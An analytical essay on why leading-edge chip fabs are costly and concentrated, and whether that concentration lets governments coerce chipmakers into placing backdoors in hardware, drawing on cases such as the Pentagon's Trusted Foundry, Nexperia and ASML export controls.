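# Chip factory costs, state coercion and the search for trustworthy computing hardware

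## How chips are made, and the argument from costly factories to compromised hardware

A computer chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that can carry many billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wires between them. Chips run phones, cars, power grids, weapons and data centres. Factories called fabs make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The newest fabs cost tens of billions of dollars each, so very few companies own one.

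Some writers on computer security and the future of technology worry that if the world's advanced chips come from a few factories that cannot move, the governments of the places where they stand can put pressure on the owners. A government might want a chipmaker to add a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control deliberately put into a product. Someone who wants a computer that no state can secretly enter may then have nowhere to buy one. Whether that follows depends a good deal on who does what in making a chip, and companies divide that work more finely than most buyers realise.

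### From an instruction set to a working computer

AMD, a Californian company, sells processors for PCs and data centres but owns no fab. It is a fabless designer, which means it designs chips and pays a foundry to produce them. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

The design starts from an instruction set architecture (ISA), the published list of commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. AMD's processors use x86, which Intel introduced in 1978 and AMD later extended. Most phones use an ISA from the British company Arm, which charges for a licence. RISC-V is an open ISA that anybody may use for free. An ISA specifies what each command does but not the circuitry that carries it out, so two processors with the same ISA can have completely different circuits.

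AMD's engineers then describe the circuit in a hardware description language, which looks much like a computer program. *Sovereignty in Information Technology* (Weber, Reith and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps that follow. Designers rarely write everything themselves. They buy ready-made blocks, or "IP cores", which they mostly cannot change. AMD's processors, for instance, contain a small security processor built around a core from Arm. Software turns the finished description into a netlist, in effect a circuit diagram, then places the parts on the chip and wires them together. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell most of this design software. The layout has to suit the particular factory that will make the chip, so the foundry gives its customers a process design kit (PDK) containing the data they need about its manufacturing process. AMD then sends the finished layout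 to the foundry, a step engineers still call "tapeout" because the layout once travelled on magnetic tape.

AMD's main foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, turns the layout into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. In the fab, lithography machines project these patterns onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch the exposed pattern, add metal and insulation, and implant impurities in the silicon that determine how the transistors conduct. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers. Leading-edge processes, the newest generations with the smallest features, need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for their finest layers, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for it. Mature processes, which are older and cheaper, don't need EUV and still supply most of the simple chips in cars and appliances.

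Next, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, mounts each on a base with electrical contacts, and tests it. AMD gives much of this work to a joint venture with the Chinese company Tongfu Microelectronics, which has plants in Malaysia and China. The chip also needs firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. AMD writes some of it, and circuit board makers and their suppliers write the rest. Andrew Huang, who built an open-source laptop called Novena with Sean Cross, writes in *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn't Solve the Trust Problem* that no modern computer will start without several pieces of closed firmware, all of which run before the owner's first instruction.

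A company such as Dell finally puts the processor into a server and sells it. By then the buyer is many steps removed from the people who made the chip. A semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, according to a 2020 article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) that even the main contractors for American weapons knew little about where the chips in them came from. A single F-35 fighter holds several hundred to more than a thousand chips, according to estimates collected in Adee's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (2008).

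### Why secure software needs honest hardware

Weber and colleagues point out that tampering at any of these steps makes everything after it untrustworthy. Software comes last, and it relies on the hardware to carry out its instructions. Suppose a program separates legitimate input from illegitimate input, but somebody has designed the chip to make it do something else entirely when it receives one particular input. Even if the program contains no mistakes and a reviewer approves every line, the attacker would still get in.

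The best-protected software has the same weakness. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. Its developers have a machine-checked mathematical proof of its security, and it has withstood an organised attack by professional hackers. But Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) note in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that the proof assumes the formal model of the hardware is accurate. They conclude that no existing proof of software security can defend against a trapdoor built into the chip during manufacture.

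Hardware security features do not remove the assumption either. Intel's SGX, for example, sets aside a protected area of the processor for secret data. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), anyone who relies on it has to trust that Intel designed the chip the way it claims and that the factory followed that design. The design is secret, so outsiders cannot fully check even Intel's claims about it. Each security check in a computer relies on a deeper one, and all of them assume that a component called the root of trust behaves correctly. That component is a piece of silicon that the user accepts without verifying it.

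Operating systems have so far been weak enough that few attackers need to target the chip itself. Weber and colleagues expect this to change as software improves, because attackers who are shut out of one layer will move to the layer below, and then to the tools used to build it. If so, better software security makes the need for trustworthy hardware more pressing.

"Trusted" and "trustworthy" have different meanings in this field. Trusted hardware is whatever a system's security depends on, whether or not it deserves that reliance. A patient whose records sit on a hospital server trusts its processor in this sense, probably without knowing that it exists. Trustworthy hardware is hardware that deserves the reliance. The World Economic Forum's *Our hardware is under cyberattack. Here's how to make it safe* (2019) describes governments, companies and individuals as buying chips "with implicit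 trust, thereby exchanging security for capability". Military usage blurs the distinction, since the Pentagon's "trusted foundry" is one that it has vetted. But the Defense Science Board did specify that trustworthiness should include confidence that nobody has stolen the secrets in a chip's design, degraded its reliability or inserted anything that does not belong there. The argument about backdoors concerns the last of these.

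"Trusted computing" is an industry programme, begun around 2000, that puts a small security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), into ordinary computers. The module stores cryptographic keys and records which software ran at start-up, so that the owner or a remote server can notice if somebody has changed it. This helps against tampering after the computer has left the factory, but not against a backdoor that was there from the beginning. The module is also a chip, so its own designer or fab could compromise it.

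### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Fabs are so costly that few exist.
2. Few fabs, which cannot move, give governments leverage over chipmakers.
3. A government can turn leverage over supply into a backdoor.
4. Users cannot detect the backdoor.
5. No adequate alternative supply exists.

Therefore users cannot obtain hardware free of state backdoors.

Leverage here means the ability to make a company comply because refusing would harm it more than complying. The obvious holder is the host government, which governs the territory where a fab, a designer or an equipment maker operates. A host government can also have leverage over fabs abroad if it controls a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that buyers cannot avoid. The Netherlands has no leading-edge fab, but it hosts ASML, whose machines are needed by every leading-edge fab that uses EUV lithography.

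Premise 3 requires more than it seems to, because a government that can cut off the supply of chips need not be able to have a backdoor put in them. It can cut off supply with a public order to a customs office. For a backdoor, it needs engineers who will build it and keep it secret for years, and a company that will go on selling the product to the customers it has betrayed. The backdoor could be a hardware Trojan, which is a hidden, malicious change to the chip's circuit, or it could be in the firmware. Some backdoors would let a state read data, while a kill switch would let someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely.

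The last two premises rule out ways for users to avoid compromised chips. If users could detect a backdoor, they could refuse the chip, and if a clean supplier existed, they could buy from it instead. Premise 5 could be true for one buyer and false for another, because it depends on what counts as "adequate". A slow chip from a mature process might be good enough for guarding passwords but useless for a data centre.

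The conclusion is slightly too strong, even if all five premises are true. The premises show that governments can put backdoors in chips and that users cannot rule this out, so users cannot obtain hardware they *know* to be free of state backdoors. The stronger claim, that users cannot obtain hardware free of state backdoors at all, requires evidence that governments have actually put backdoors in chips everywhere.

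### Where the argument comes from

No single source sets out all five premises. The argument combines claims that different people made for different purposes, and not all of them fit together.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann supply the part of the argument about backdoors. Writing for the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies future technologies, they rank supply-chain risk as the second-hardest problem in secure computing, after insecure operating systems. They think American intelligence has probably already used secret legal orders to have trapdoors put into processors, and they judge the one trustworthy alternative they describe too slow for anybody to adopt. The price of a fab does not matter to their argument, because a government can legally compel AMD, which has no fab, as easily as Intel, which has many. Their argument therefore does not need premises 1 and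 2.

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay about chip factories (fabs) rather than backdoors, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks whether governments could delay whole brain emulation, the running of a human mind as software, by slowing the progress of computer chips. Gwern concludes that they probably could, because chipmaking is so concentrated. By the essay's count, fewer than 14 companies do most of the world's chip manufacturing, and their few sites supply nearly every other industry. Guards can protect a fab from terrorists but not from cruise missiles, and a secret replacement would be hard to hide because fabs use so much power and water. States therefore have power over fabs that smaller groups lack. But the power Gwern describes is the power to regulate, close or destroy a fab, and destroying a fab doesn't give a government a backdoor into its chips.

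*Gaming the Future*, a book by Miller, Peterson and Duettmann that Duettmann (2024) later updated and simplified, does not connect factory costs to compromised hardware. Its updated chapter on cyber threats, *Uphold Voluntarism*, repeats the case about trapdoors and strengthens it in places, but never mentions what a fab costs or how few there are. The chapter cites demonstrations of trapdoors in a chip's analog circuitry that are extremely hard to detect, and states that no manufacturer can build hardware that is both competitive and "credibly correct". Any chipmaker, however honest, would have to spend vastly more to show that its chips were clean than to make clean chips. Even a hundred competing foundries would barely reduce this problem. Premise 5 therefore has two versions, one about too few makers and one about makers who cannot prove their honesty, and a remedy for one may do nothing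 for the other.

The Pentagon's advisers came closest to making the whole argument, and did so earlier. In *Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), the Defense Science Board still described the American military's reliance on foreign chips as modest. Three years later the National Security Agency opened its own chip plant, run by National Semiconductor, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). By 2005 the Defense Science Board considered that plant obsolete and the cost of keeping it near the state of the art prohibitive. American companies, under pressure to earn more on their capital, had handed manufacturing to foundries, and most of the leading-edge foundries were abroad. The board warned that foreign governments might deny the United States critical chips, that the chips it did receive might contain Trojan horses, and that neither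 electrical testing nor reverse engineering would reliably find them. It also found that the country no longer had a diverse base of manufacturers able to meet its need for trusted chips. A later task force of the board considered a foundry owned by the Defense Department but rejected it because of the capital cost, according to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*.

That covers a good part of the list, and even one of the richest buyers in the world did not find it feasible to own a trustworthy fab. But the board's 2005 summary treats denial of supply and tampering as separate dangers. It describes tampering by "adversary agents" who get at a chip during design or fabrication, and does not mention a government pressuring a fab's owner to do it. The summary is also concerned with protecting the US government, which is itself a suspect for a hospital in Germany or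 a bank in Brazil. Weber and colleagues do write for users outside the countries that dominate the supply chain, and they connect concentration with insecure products. But they attribute that connection to weak competition, so they also give little support to premise 3, the step from control over supply to a backdoor.

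## Why chip factories cost so much and why so few remain

Premise 1 is that fabs are so costly that few exist. Nobody disputes that the newest fabs are extremely expensive, but people disagree about whether the expense is why so few companies own one.

### What a leading-edge fab costs

A large chip factory for the newest process costs $20 billion to $30 billion, according to American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, a 2025 analysis of Intel's decline. TSMC's plans suggest a similar cost per plant. On its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC promised another $100 billion for its Arizona site, bringing its total commitment there to $265 billion. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected the new money to pay for four or more plants, including some for packaging.

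Much of that money goes to machines. An EUV lithography machine costs roughly $200 million, and ASML's newest version, High-NA EUV, which prints finer patterns, costs nearly twice as much. Intel, trying to catch up, negotiated for the first of these. TSMC plans to wait until 2030, when Wei expects the machines to be cheap enough for mass production, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October 2026 earnings call.

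TSMC's yearly capital spending has risen quickly with demand for AI chips. The company forecast up to $42 billion for 2025, according to RTÉ's *TSMC expects AI megatrend to strengthen, as profit blows past forecasts*. For 2026 it first planned $52 billion to $56 billion, then raised this to $60 billion to $64 billion in July. It kept that budget in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC is therefore spending more in a year than the roughly $50 billion that the US Congress set aside in the CHIPS Act of 2022 to revive American chipmaking.

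Extra money does little to speed up a new chip factory. A fab takes two to four years to build, equip and bring to full output, according to *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hunt, 2022). That assumes the company already has a manufacturing process. TSMC puts the total at five to seven years when developing a new process is included. A newcomer who started today with unlimited funds would probably sell its first wafers in the early 2030s, and TSMC would be using newer processes by then.

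Rock's law, the usual summary of rising fab costs, holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. It is named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. Recent figures suggest a slower rise. Intel began a fab in Arizona in 2011 with a budget of more than $5 billion. Under Rock's law, an equivalent fab in 2025 would have cost about $57 billion. The actual cost was $20 billion to $30 billion, which implies a doubling every five to seven years, still far faster than general inflation.

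These comparisons are rough, because a "fab" has no standard size. TSMC's categories range from "mini-fabs", which start processing about 10,000 wafers a month, to "giga-fabs", which start more than 100,000. *Reshoring and Restoring* (Achilles, Peinert and Rangel, 2024) estimates that a leading-edge fab costs only about $10 billion. The report was written for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies.

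### Why the second-largest producer struggles

Most of the money spent on a fab is a sunk cost, meaning the owner cannot get it back by closing down. The owner also pays it whether the machines are busy or idle, so the cost per wafer depends heavily on how many wafers the fab makes.

A hypothetical fab costs $20 billion and makes 50,000 wafers a month for five years, or 3 million wafers in all, so each wafer has to carry about $6,700 of capital cost. If the fab runs half empty, it makes 1.5 million wafers and each carries about $13,300. Both figures leave out interest. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, the full fab's figure rises to about $8,800.

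Suppose also that materials, labour and power cost $5,000 a wafer, and that customers pay $15,000. The full fab spends about $11,700 a wafer and earns $2 billion a year. A second company with an identical fab and half the orders spends about $18,300 a wafer and loses $1 billion a year. It can't charge more, because customers would go to the first company.

The first company could also cut its price sharply. It has already spent its $20 billion, so it is better off taking any order that brings in more than $5,000 a wafer than leaving a machine idle. Anyone still deciding whether to build a fab can foresee this and may sensibly spend the money on something else.

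A fab half the size would let the second company avoid the problem only if it cost half as much to build and run. In practice, small fabs cost more per wafer. TSMC describes operating costs as "high" at its mini-fabs and "low" at its giga-fabs. Economists use the term "minimum efficient scale" for the smallest output at which average cost is near its minimum, and in leading-edge chipmaking that output is very large.

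American Affairs explains that breakdowns are one reason chipmaking favors large factories. EUV machines need regular maintenance and sometimes fail, and the whole line slows down when one stops. A fab that needs two of them might have to buy a third as a spare, which raises its spending on the machines by 50 percent, while a fab that needs twenty might manage with two spares, an increase of only 10 percent.

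Practice is another, because every process ruins some chips, and engineers learn to ruin fewer by running wafers and studying what went wrong. The proportion of chips that work is called the yield. About 264 typical Intel processors fit on a wafer, and at a yield of 85 percent about 224 work. In the example above, the full fab's capital cost is then about $30 per working chip. If the half-empty fab has learned less and its yield is 70 percent, the figure is about $72. Intel and TSMC have also tended to perfect a process in one fab and then copy the line exactly in others, so a company with several fabs learns most lessons only once.

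Intel's history follows this pattern fairly closely. In 2014 it made 300 million to 400 million processors, which filled several fabs. By 2023 sales had fallen to between 190 million and 230 million, too few to fill one efficient fab, since a single giga-fab could make about 260 million. Intel tried to make chips for other companies, but they had reason to fear that it would put its own products first or learn too much about theirs. By April 2024 outside factories were making about 30 percent of the silicon in Intel's chips, and its most advanced designs went to TSMC. That autumn Intel announced a quarterly loss of $16 billion, the largest in its history, though part of this came from writing off failed projects.

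New entrants have the same difficulty, even with rich owners. Elon Musk plans a giant chip plant called Terafab. In October 2026 TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the plant's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC must operate any shared fab, as 张 reported.

### How concentrated each part of the industry is

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the standard measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of ten equal-sized companies scores 1,000. Under their 2023 guidelines, the US antitrust agencies consider any market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

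The foundry shares below are estimates by the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The figures for leading-edge chips, mature chips and DRAM (a computer's main working memory) are based on Hunt's data for 2021. The design software share is a common industry estimate. The industry names its processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Where only the number of suppliers or their combined share is known, the table gives the lowest score consistent with that information.

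| Part of the industry | Main suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All foundry work, by revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | over 5,300 |
| Leading-edge foundry work (5 nm), by capacity, 2021 | TSMC 85%, Samsung 15% | about 7,450 |
| Mature logic chips (20 nm and older), by territory, 2021 | Taiwan 35%, China 28%, Japan 9%, United States 8% | about 2,300 |
| DRAM, 2021 | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | at least 3,333 |
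| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, about 75% together | at least 1,875 |

Foundry work has quickly become much more concentrated. Achilles and colleagues calculated a concentration index of 3,621 for the third quarter of 2023, when TSMC had 58 percent of the market by revenue. Its share of the world's wafers is smaller, because it charges far more for a leading-edge wafer than its competitors charge for a mature one.

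The number of companies making leading-edge chips has fallen with almost every generation. Achilles and colleagues list eight that could make chips at 28 to 32 nm but only three, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, at 7 nm and below. Their list leaves out SMIC, a state-backed Chinese foundry that has made 7 nm chips without EUV machines. Hunt's capacity figures for 2021 predate the newest American fabs of TSMC and Intel, so Taiwan's share may now be somewhat lower.

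For mature chips the table counts territories instead of companies, because a host government has power over every fab on its soil. Even so, the score is less than a third of the score for leading-edge chips, where each territory had one supplier. South Korea, Europe and South-East Asia also make mature chips, and many companies own mature fabs. Hunt estimated that a subsidy of around $2 billion would be enough to get a mature fab built in the United States, compared with nearly $6 billion for a leading-edge fab. Second-hand fabs can be cheaper still. In 2019 the American company onsemi agreed to buy a working fab in East Fishkill, New York, for $430 million, about 2 percent of the price of a new giga-fab.

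Premise 1 is therefore mostly wrong about mature chips. Despite their low cost, Achilles and colleagues describe thin margins, price wars and overcapacity, made worse by subsidised Chinese competitors. American companies have closed old fabs without replacing them.

The highest score in the table has little to do with the price of a fab. ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines because the technology was extraordinarily hard to develop. American national laboratories did much of the early research, an American industry consortium invited ASML to join in 1999, and ASML then spent two decades making the machines work. Design software also has few suppliers, though they need no factories. Cheaper fabs would not ease either chokepoint.

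### The Pentagon's attempt to buy a secure supply

The US Defense Department has tried to avoid the cost of building a fab by sharing a commercial one. In 2004, after the National Security Agency's own chip plant fell behind, the department signed a long-term agreement with IBM to use its fabs in New York and Vermont. The Trusted Foundry programme gave the military vetted staff and secure handling, while IBM's other customers paid for most of the equipment.

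This depended on IBM staying in the business, which it did not want to do. In 2015 it transferred its fabs to GlobalFoundries, which the government of Abu Dhabi had created from AMD's old factories. According to American Affairs, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them, in return for a promise to keep making the chips IBM needed. A company owned by a foreign government thus became the Pentagon's main trusted supplier. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7 nm chips, and its most advanced process is still 12 nm. The East Fishkill fab that onsemi bought so cheaply was one of the two that IBM had used for the programme.

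The Pentagon could do little about this, because it buys too few chips. The US government's share of semiconductor purchases fell from 47 percent in 1960 to 5 percent in 1973, according to Achilles and colleagues. The Defense Department now accounts for less than 1 percent of the market. World chip sales were about $630 billion in 2024, so the department's spending was at most around $6 billion, covering everything from simple sensors to the processors in fighter aircraft.

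Small production runs make the problem worse. A new leading-edge chip can cost $1 billion to design and test before production begins. That adds $10 to the cost of each chip if a phone company sells 100 million of them, but $100,000 if an air force needs only 10,000.

American Affairs concludes that the department cannot create leading-edge suppliers of its own, for economic and technical reasons. The department's latest attempt again relies on sharing a commercial fab. In 2024 it committed up to $3 billion to a "secure enclave" for military chips within Intel, which was then losing money and trying to find enough customers to fill its new plants.

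### Whether cost or policy caused the concentration

Achilles and colleagues accept that chipmaking needs a lot of capital, but they deny that this explains why so few companies are left. They write that "this consolidation is the result of business practices, not economies of scale".

Part of their case is historical. In the 1950s antitrust pressure forced AT&T, where the transistor was invented, to license its patents widely. In 1952, 40 companies paid $25,000 each for access to the whole portfolio. The Pentagon also insisted on having two suppliers for its chips. In the 1980s and 1990s the United States strengthened patents, created a separate legal protection for chip layouts and relaxed its antitrust policy. In their account, these changes let designers such as Qualcomm and Broadcom make large profits without owning a fab, and left manufacturing to a few foundries in East Asia.

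Achilles and colleagues also blame exclusive deals. Apple bought all of TSMC's 3 nm capacity for 2023, so other designers had to wait for the best process and TSMC had a guaranteed customer for its most expensive fabs. Nine of the ten largest American chip companies paid $239 billion to their shareholders over five years. Achilles and colleagues argue that these companies would have spent the money on fabs if economies of scale were what mattered.

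Their main comparison is with memory chips. A leading-edge memory fab is about as expensive and as hard to run as a fab for logic chips, which do a computer's calculations. Yet they describe the memory business as intensely competitive, with thin margins and companies that still own their factories.

I would put less weight on that comparison than they do.

Three companies supplied all the world's DRAM when Hunt wrote, so the market's concentration index was at least 3,333. That is close to the foundry business's 3,621, which Achilles and colleagues call highly concentrated. The thin margins also came during a slump. By July 2026, Wei joked that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, compared with TSMC's 67.7 percent.

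The payments to shareholders fit the cost explanation as well, because a company that expects to lose money on a new fab will give its cash to shareholders instead. Intel did eventually try investing more. Under Pat Gelsinger, its chief executive from 2021 to 2024, it began a $100 billion plan to catch up with TSMC, and record losses followed. Achilles and colleagues also concede in their own history that, from the 1990s, new fabs became too expensive for all but a handful of giants such as Intel.

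But economies of scale within a single factory do not fully explain the concentration either. Hunt put the smallest cost-effective DRAM fab at 100,000 wafers a month, about 6 percent of the world's capacity. At that size, the market had room for sixteen companies with one efficient fab each, but it had only three companies. TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan alone, far more than it needs to reach the minimum efficient scale of one fab.

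The cost explanation therefore has to rely on company-wide advantages. Developing a process costs the same whether a company uses it in one fab or ten, and a company with ten can copy a line that already works. These advantages are real, but their size is hard to estimate. American Affairs acknowledges that hard numbers on foundry economics are scarce, and it draws much of its evidence about scale from TSMC's public presentations.

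The two explanations can also work together. In the 2000s Intel paid computer makers large rebates to use its processors and limit their purchases from AMD. AMD gave up its fabs in 2008, and the following year Intel paid it $1.25 billion to settle AMD's lawsuit over the rebates. AMD had other problems, so the rebates may not have been decisive. But if a chipmaker needs volume to afford its next fab, a competitor that takes enough of that volume can push it out of manufacturing for good. Apple's deal with TSMC, by contrast, gave the largest foundry still more volume. Exclusive deals do more lasting damage in an industry with large economies of scale than elsewhere.

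Cost probably limits leading-edge chipmaking to a handful of companies, while policy and business conduct help determine whether there is one strong producer or several. Even Achilles and colleagues call for only four independent leading-edge foundries, so premise 1 would still hold under most of their reforms.

Policy has more influence over where fabs are built. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. That is a modest reduction for a company that keeps about two-thirds of its revenue after production costs. Nobody can move a finished fab, but TSMC can evidently afford to build new ones in other countries.

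## What leverage governments have over chipmakers

Premise 2 is that governments have leverage over chipmakers because fabs are few and cannot move. A company choosing a site for its next fab can bargain, because several countries want it. Once the fab is built, the company cannot take its investment elsewhere, and the host government can make demands that would earlier have driven it to another country. Governments can also pressure chipmakers that own no factory on their territory, or no factory anywhere, and some of the largest confrontations since 2025 have been of this kind.

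### How sunk capital shifts power to the host

Raymond Vernon, an American economist, called this shift the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). At first the host government has to offer incentives, because the company could invest somewhere else. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that once the company has invested, its assets become hostages. The government can raise taxes, add conditions or, at worst, take the plant. Vernon's theory seemed to fit the 1970s, when developing countries nationalised many foreign mines and oil fields.

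Suppose a company has a finished fab that will earn it $20 billion over its remaining life, after running costs. If the company leaves, it can sell the machines for $6 billion, so it is better off staying as long as the host government's demands cost it less than $14 billion. If the fab cost $18 billion to build, the project was worth only $2 billion to the company before construction, and a demand for $3 billion would have ended it. Building the fab therefore increased the amount the host could extract from the company by $12 billion.

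A host government will rarely get near that ceiling, because losing the fab would hurt the host too. If a closure would cost the country $10 billion in jobs, taxes and chips, the company may doubt that the government would risk it to get $3 billion. The ceiling also falls as the machines age. When the fab has $3 billion of earnings left and a resale value of $1 billion, the host can extract at most $2 billion. To keep its leverage, the host needs the company to keep investing, but a company that has just paid a large ransom will probably build its next fab in another country.

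Manufacturing fits Vernon's theory less well than mining does. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. The relative strength of company and host explained the outcomes, but power did not shift steadily towards the host as it had in mining and oil. Hosts could gain power where the technology was mature and the plant was not part of a closely connected global operation. Where technology kept changing, the company lost power very slowly and could even gain it. Kobrin measured success by the share of each subsidiary that the parent managed to own, which is a poor guide to subtler demands.

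A leading-edge fab ties up as much money as a very large mine, but its technology is out of date within a few years. A government that seized a copper mine could keep selling copper, whereas one that seized TSMC's Arizona fabs would get processes that engineers in Taiwan developed, and it would soon need newer ones. Mature fabs would be more useful to seize, because their technology is stable and a new owner could keep them running. But their owners have less to lose. For example, onsemi paid only $430 million for the whole East Fishkill fab.

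### How control of a hub gives leverage

Vernon's theory covers governments that have a company's plant in their territory. It does not explain how the United States, which has no maker of EUV machines, helped keep a Dutch company from selling them to China.

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. It can also shut others out of the network, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

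Farrell and Newman tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury compelled SWIFT to secretly hand over financial data. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under sanctions. A state with a hub also needs suitable laws and agencies to exploit it. The United States has used the internet heavily for surveillance but has seldom cut anyone off from it, partly because it has no institutions designed to make technology companies do so.

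Governments have mainly used chokepoints in the chip industry. The panopticon effect is closer to the worry about backdoors, since SWIFT's customers kept using a service that was secretly passing their data to the US Treasury. But SWIFT already held that data, whereas a chipmaker would have to alter its product to add a backdoor.

Fishman, a former American sanctions official, argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly over a hub, not just the largest market share, to use it as a chokepoint. The dollar is on one side of nearly 90 percent of currency trades, Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. ASML easily meets this standard and TSMC meets it for leading-edge foundry work, but no maker of mature chips comes close.

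Both theories leave out money, which matters a great deal in an industry partly funded by public grants. In practice, governments get leverage over chipmakers from four sources: territory, essential inputs, market access, and subsidy or ownership.

### Territory: the fight over Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple components such as diodes and single transistors, and every new car contains hundreds of them. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government, fearing that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China, invoked a 1952 law that let it block or reverse the company's decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

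The United States had already put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. Court papers later showed that in June 2025 American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to avoid the same restrictions.

China also had a Nexperia plant. The company makes most of its wafers in Europe but packages about 70 percent of its chips in China, mainly in Dongguan. On 4 October China banned exports of those chips. Within weeks Honda had stopped a factory in Mexico, and European carmakers were warning that they might have to halt production too. China began allowing exports again in early November, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

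The court's measures stayed in force, and Nexperia has in effect split in two. By September 2026 Wingtech had persuaded a court in Dongguan to freeze about $300 million in assets of Nexperia and a related equipment maker, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026). In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or pay up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no effect in China, as Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reported. The court-appointed officials in charge of Nexperia are looking for investors to take a stake in the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

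Both governments had leverage because part of Nexperia was on their soil, but neither relied on an expensive fab. Nexperia's parts often sell for a few cents, and a packaging plant costs far less than a fab. China's advantage was that carmakers had only weeks of stock, while testing and approving a replacement part can take months. A cheap plant can therefore give its host strong leverage for a short time, until customers find another supplier.

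### Essential inputs: ASML and the reach of American law

In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse, and no Chinese fab has ever received one. Besides diplomatic influence, the United States had some legal leverage over ASML because the company builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, at Cymer, which it bought in 2013.

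American officials have since relied more on the foreign direct product rule. Export controls normally apply to goods that leave a country's territory, but this rule extends them to goods made abroad with American technology or machines. Nearly every fab in the world uses some American machines, so in principle the rule can cover almost any advanced chip.

In 2020 the US Commerce Department applied the rule to chips for Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Huawei was one of TSMC's biggest customers, and TSMC made Huawei's chips in Taiwan. TSMC still stopped supplying Huawei that September, because it could replace a large customer but not its American machines. In October 2022 the department extended the rule to advanced AI chips for China and restricted exports of American chipmaking machines. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023. When the United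 States applied the rule to chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted both countries.

A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, could end that restraint. It would press the Netherlands and Japan to copy American restrictions on sales to China. If they refused, the United States could bring their machines under its own controls, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The bill would affect immersion DUV machines, an older kind of lithography machine that SMIC has used to make its 7 nm chips, as well as spare parts and maintenance for machines ASML has already sold. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

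Congress had not passed the bill by 8 December 2026. Its supporters have attached it to the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego considers the measure too broad in its present form, and it may be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to try to stop it. The Dutch cabinet holds that the Netherlands should decide for itself what its companies export.

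A ban on servicing chipmaking machines could hurt Chinese fabs more than a ban on selling new ones, because the fabs already own many of them. Without parts and visiting engineers, those machines would gradually stop working.

ASML may also have a faster method. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely and had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this if China invaded Taiwan. ASML and TSMC declined to comment, and there is no public record of ASML switching off a customer's machine.

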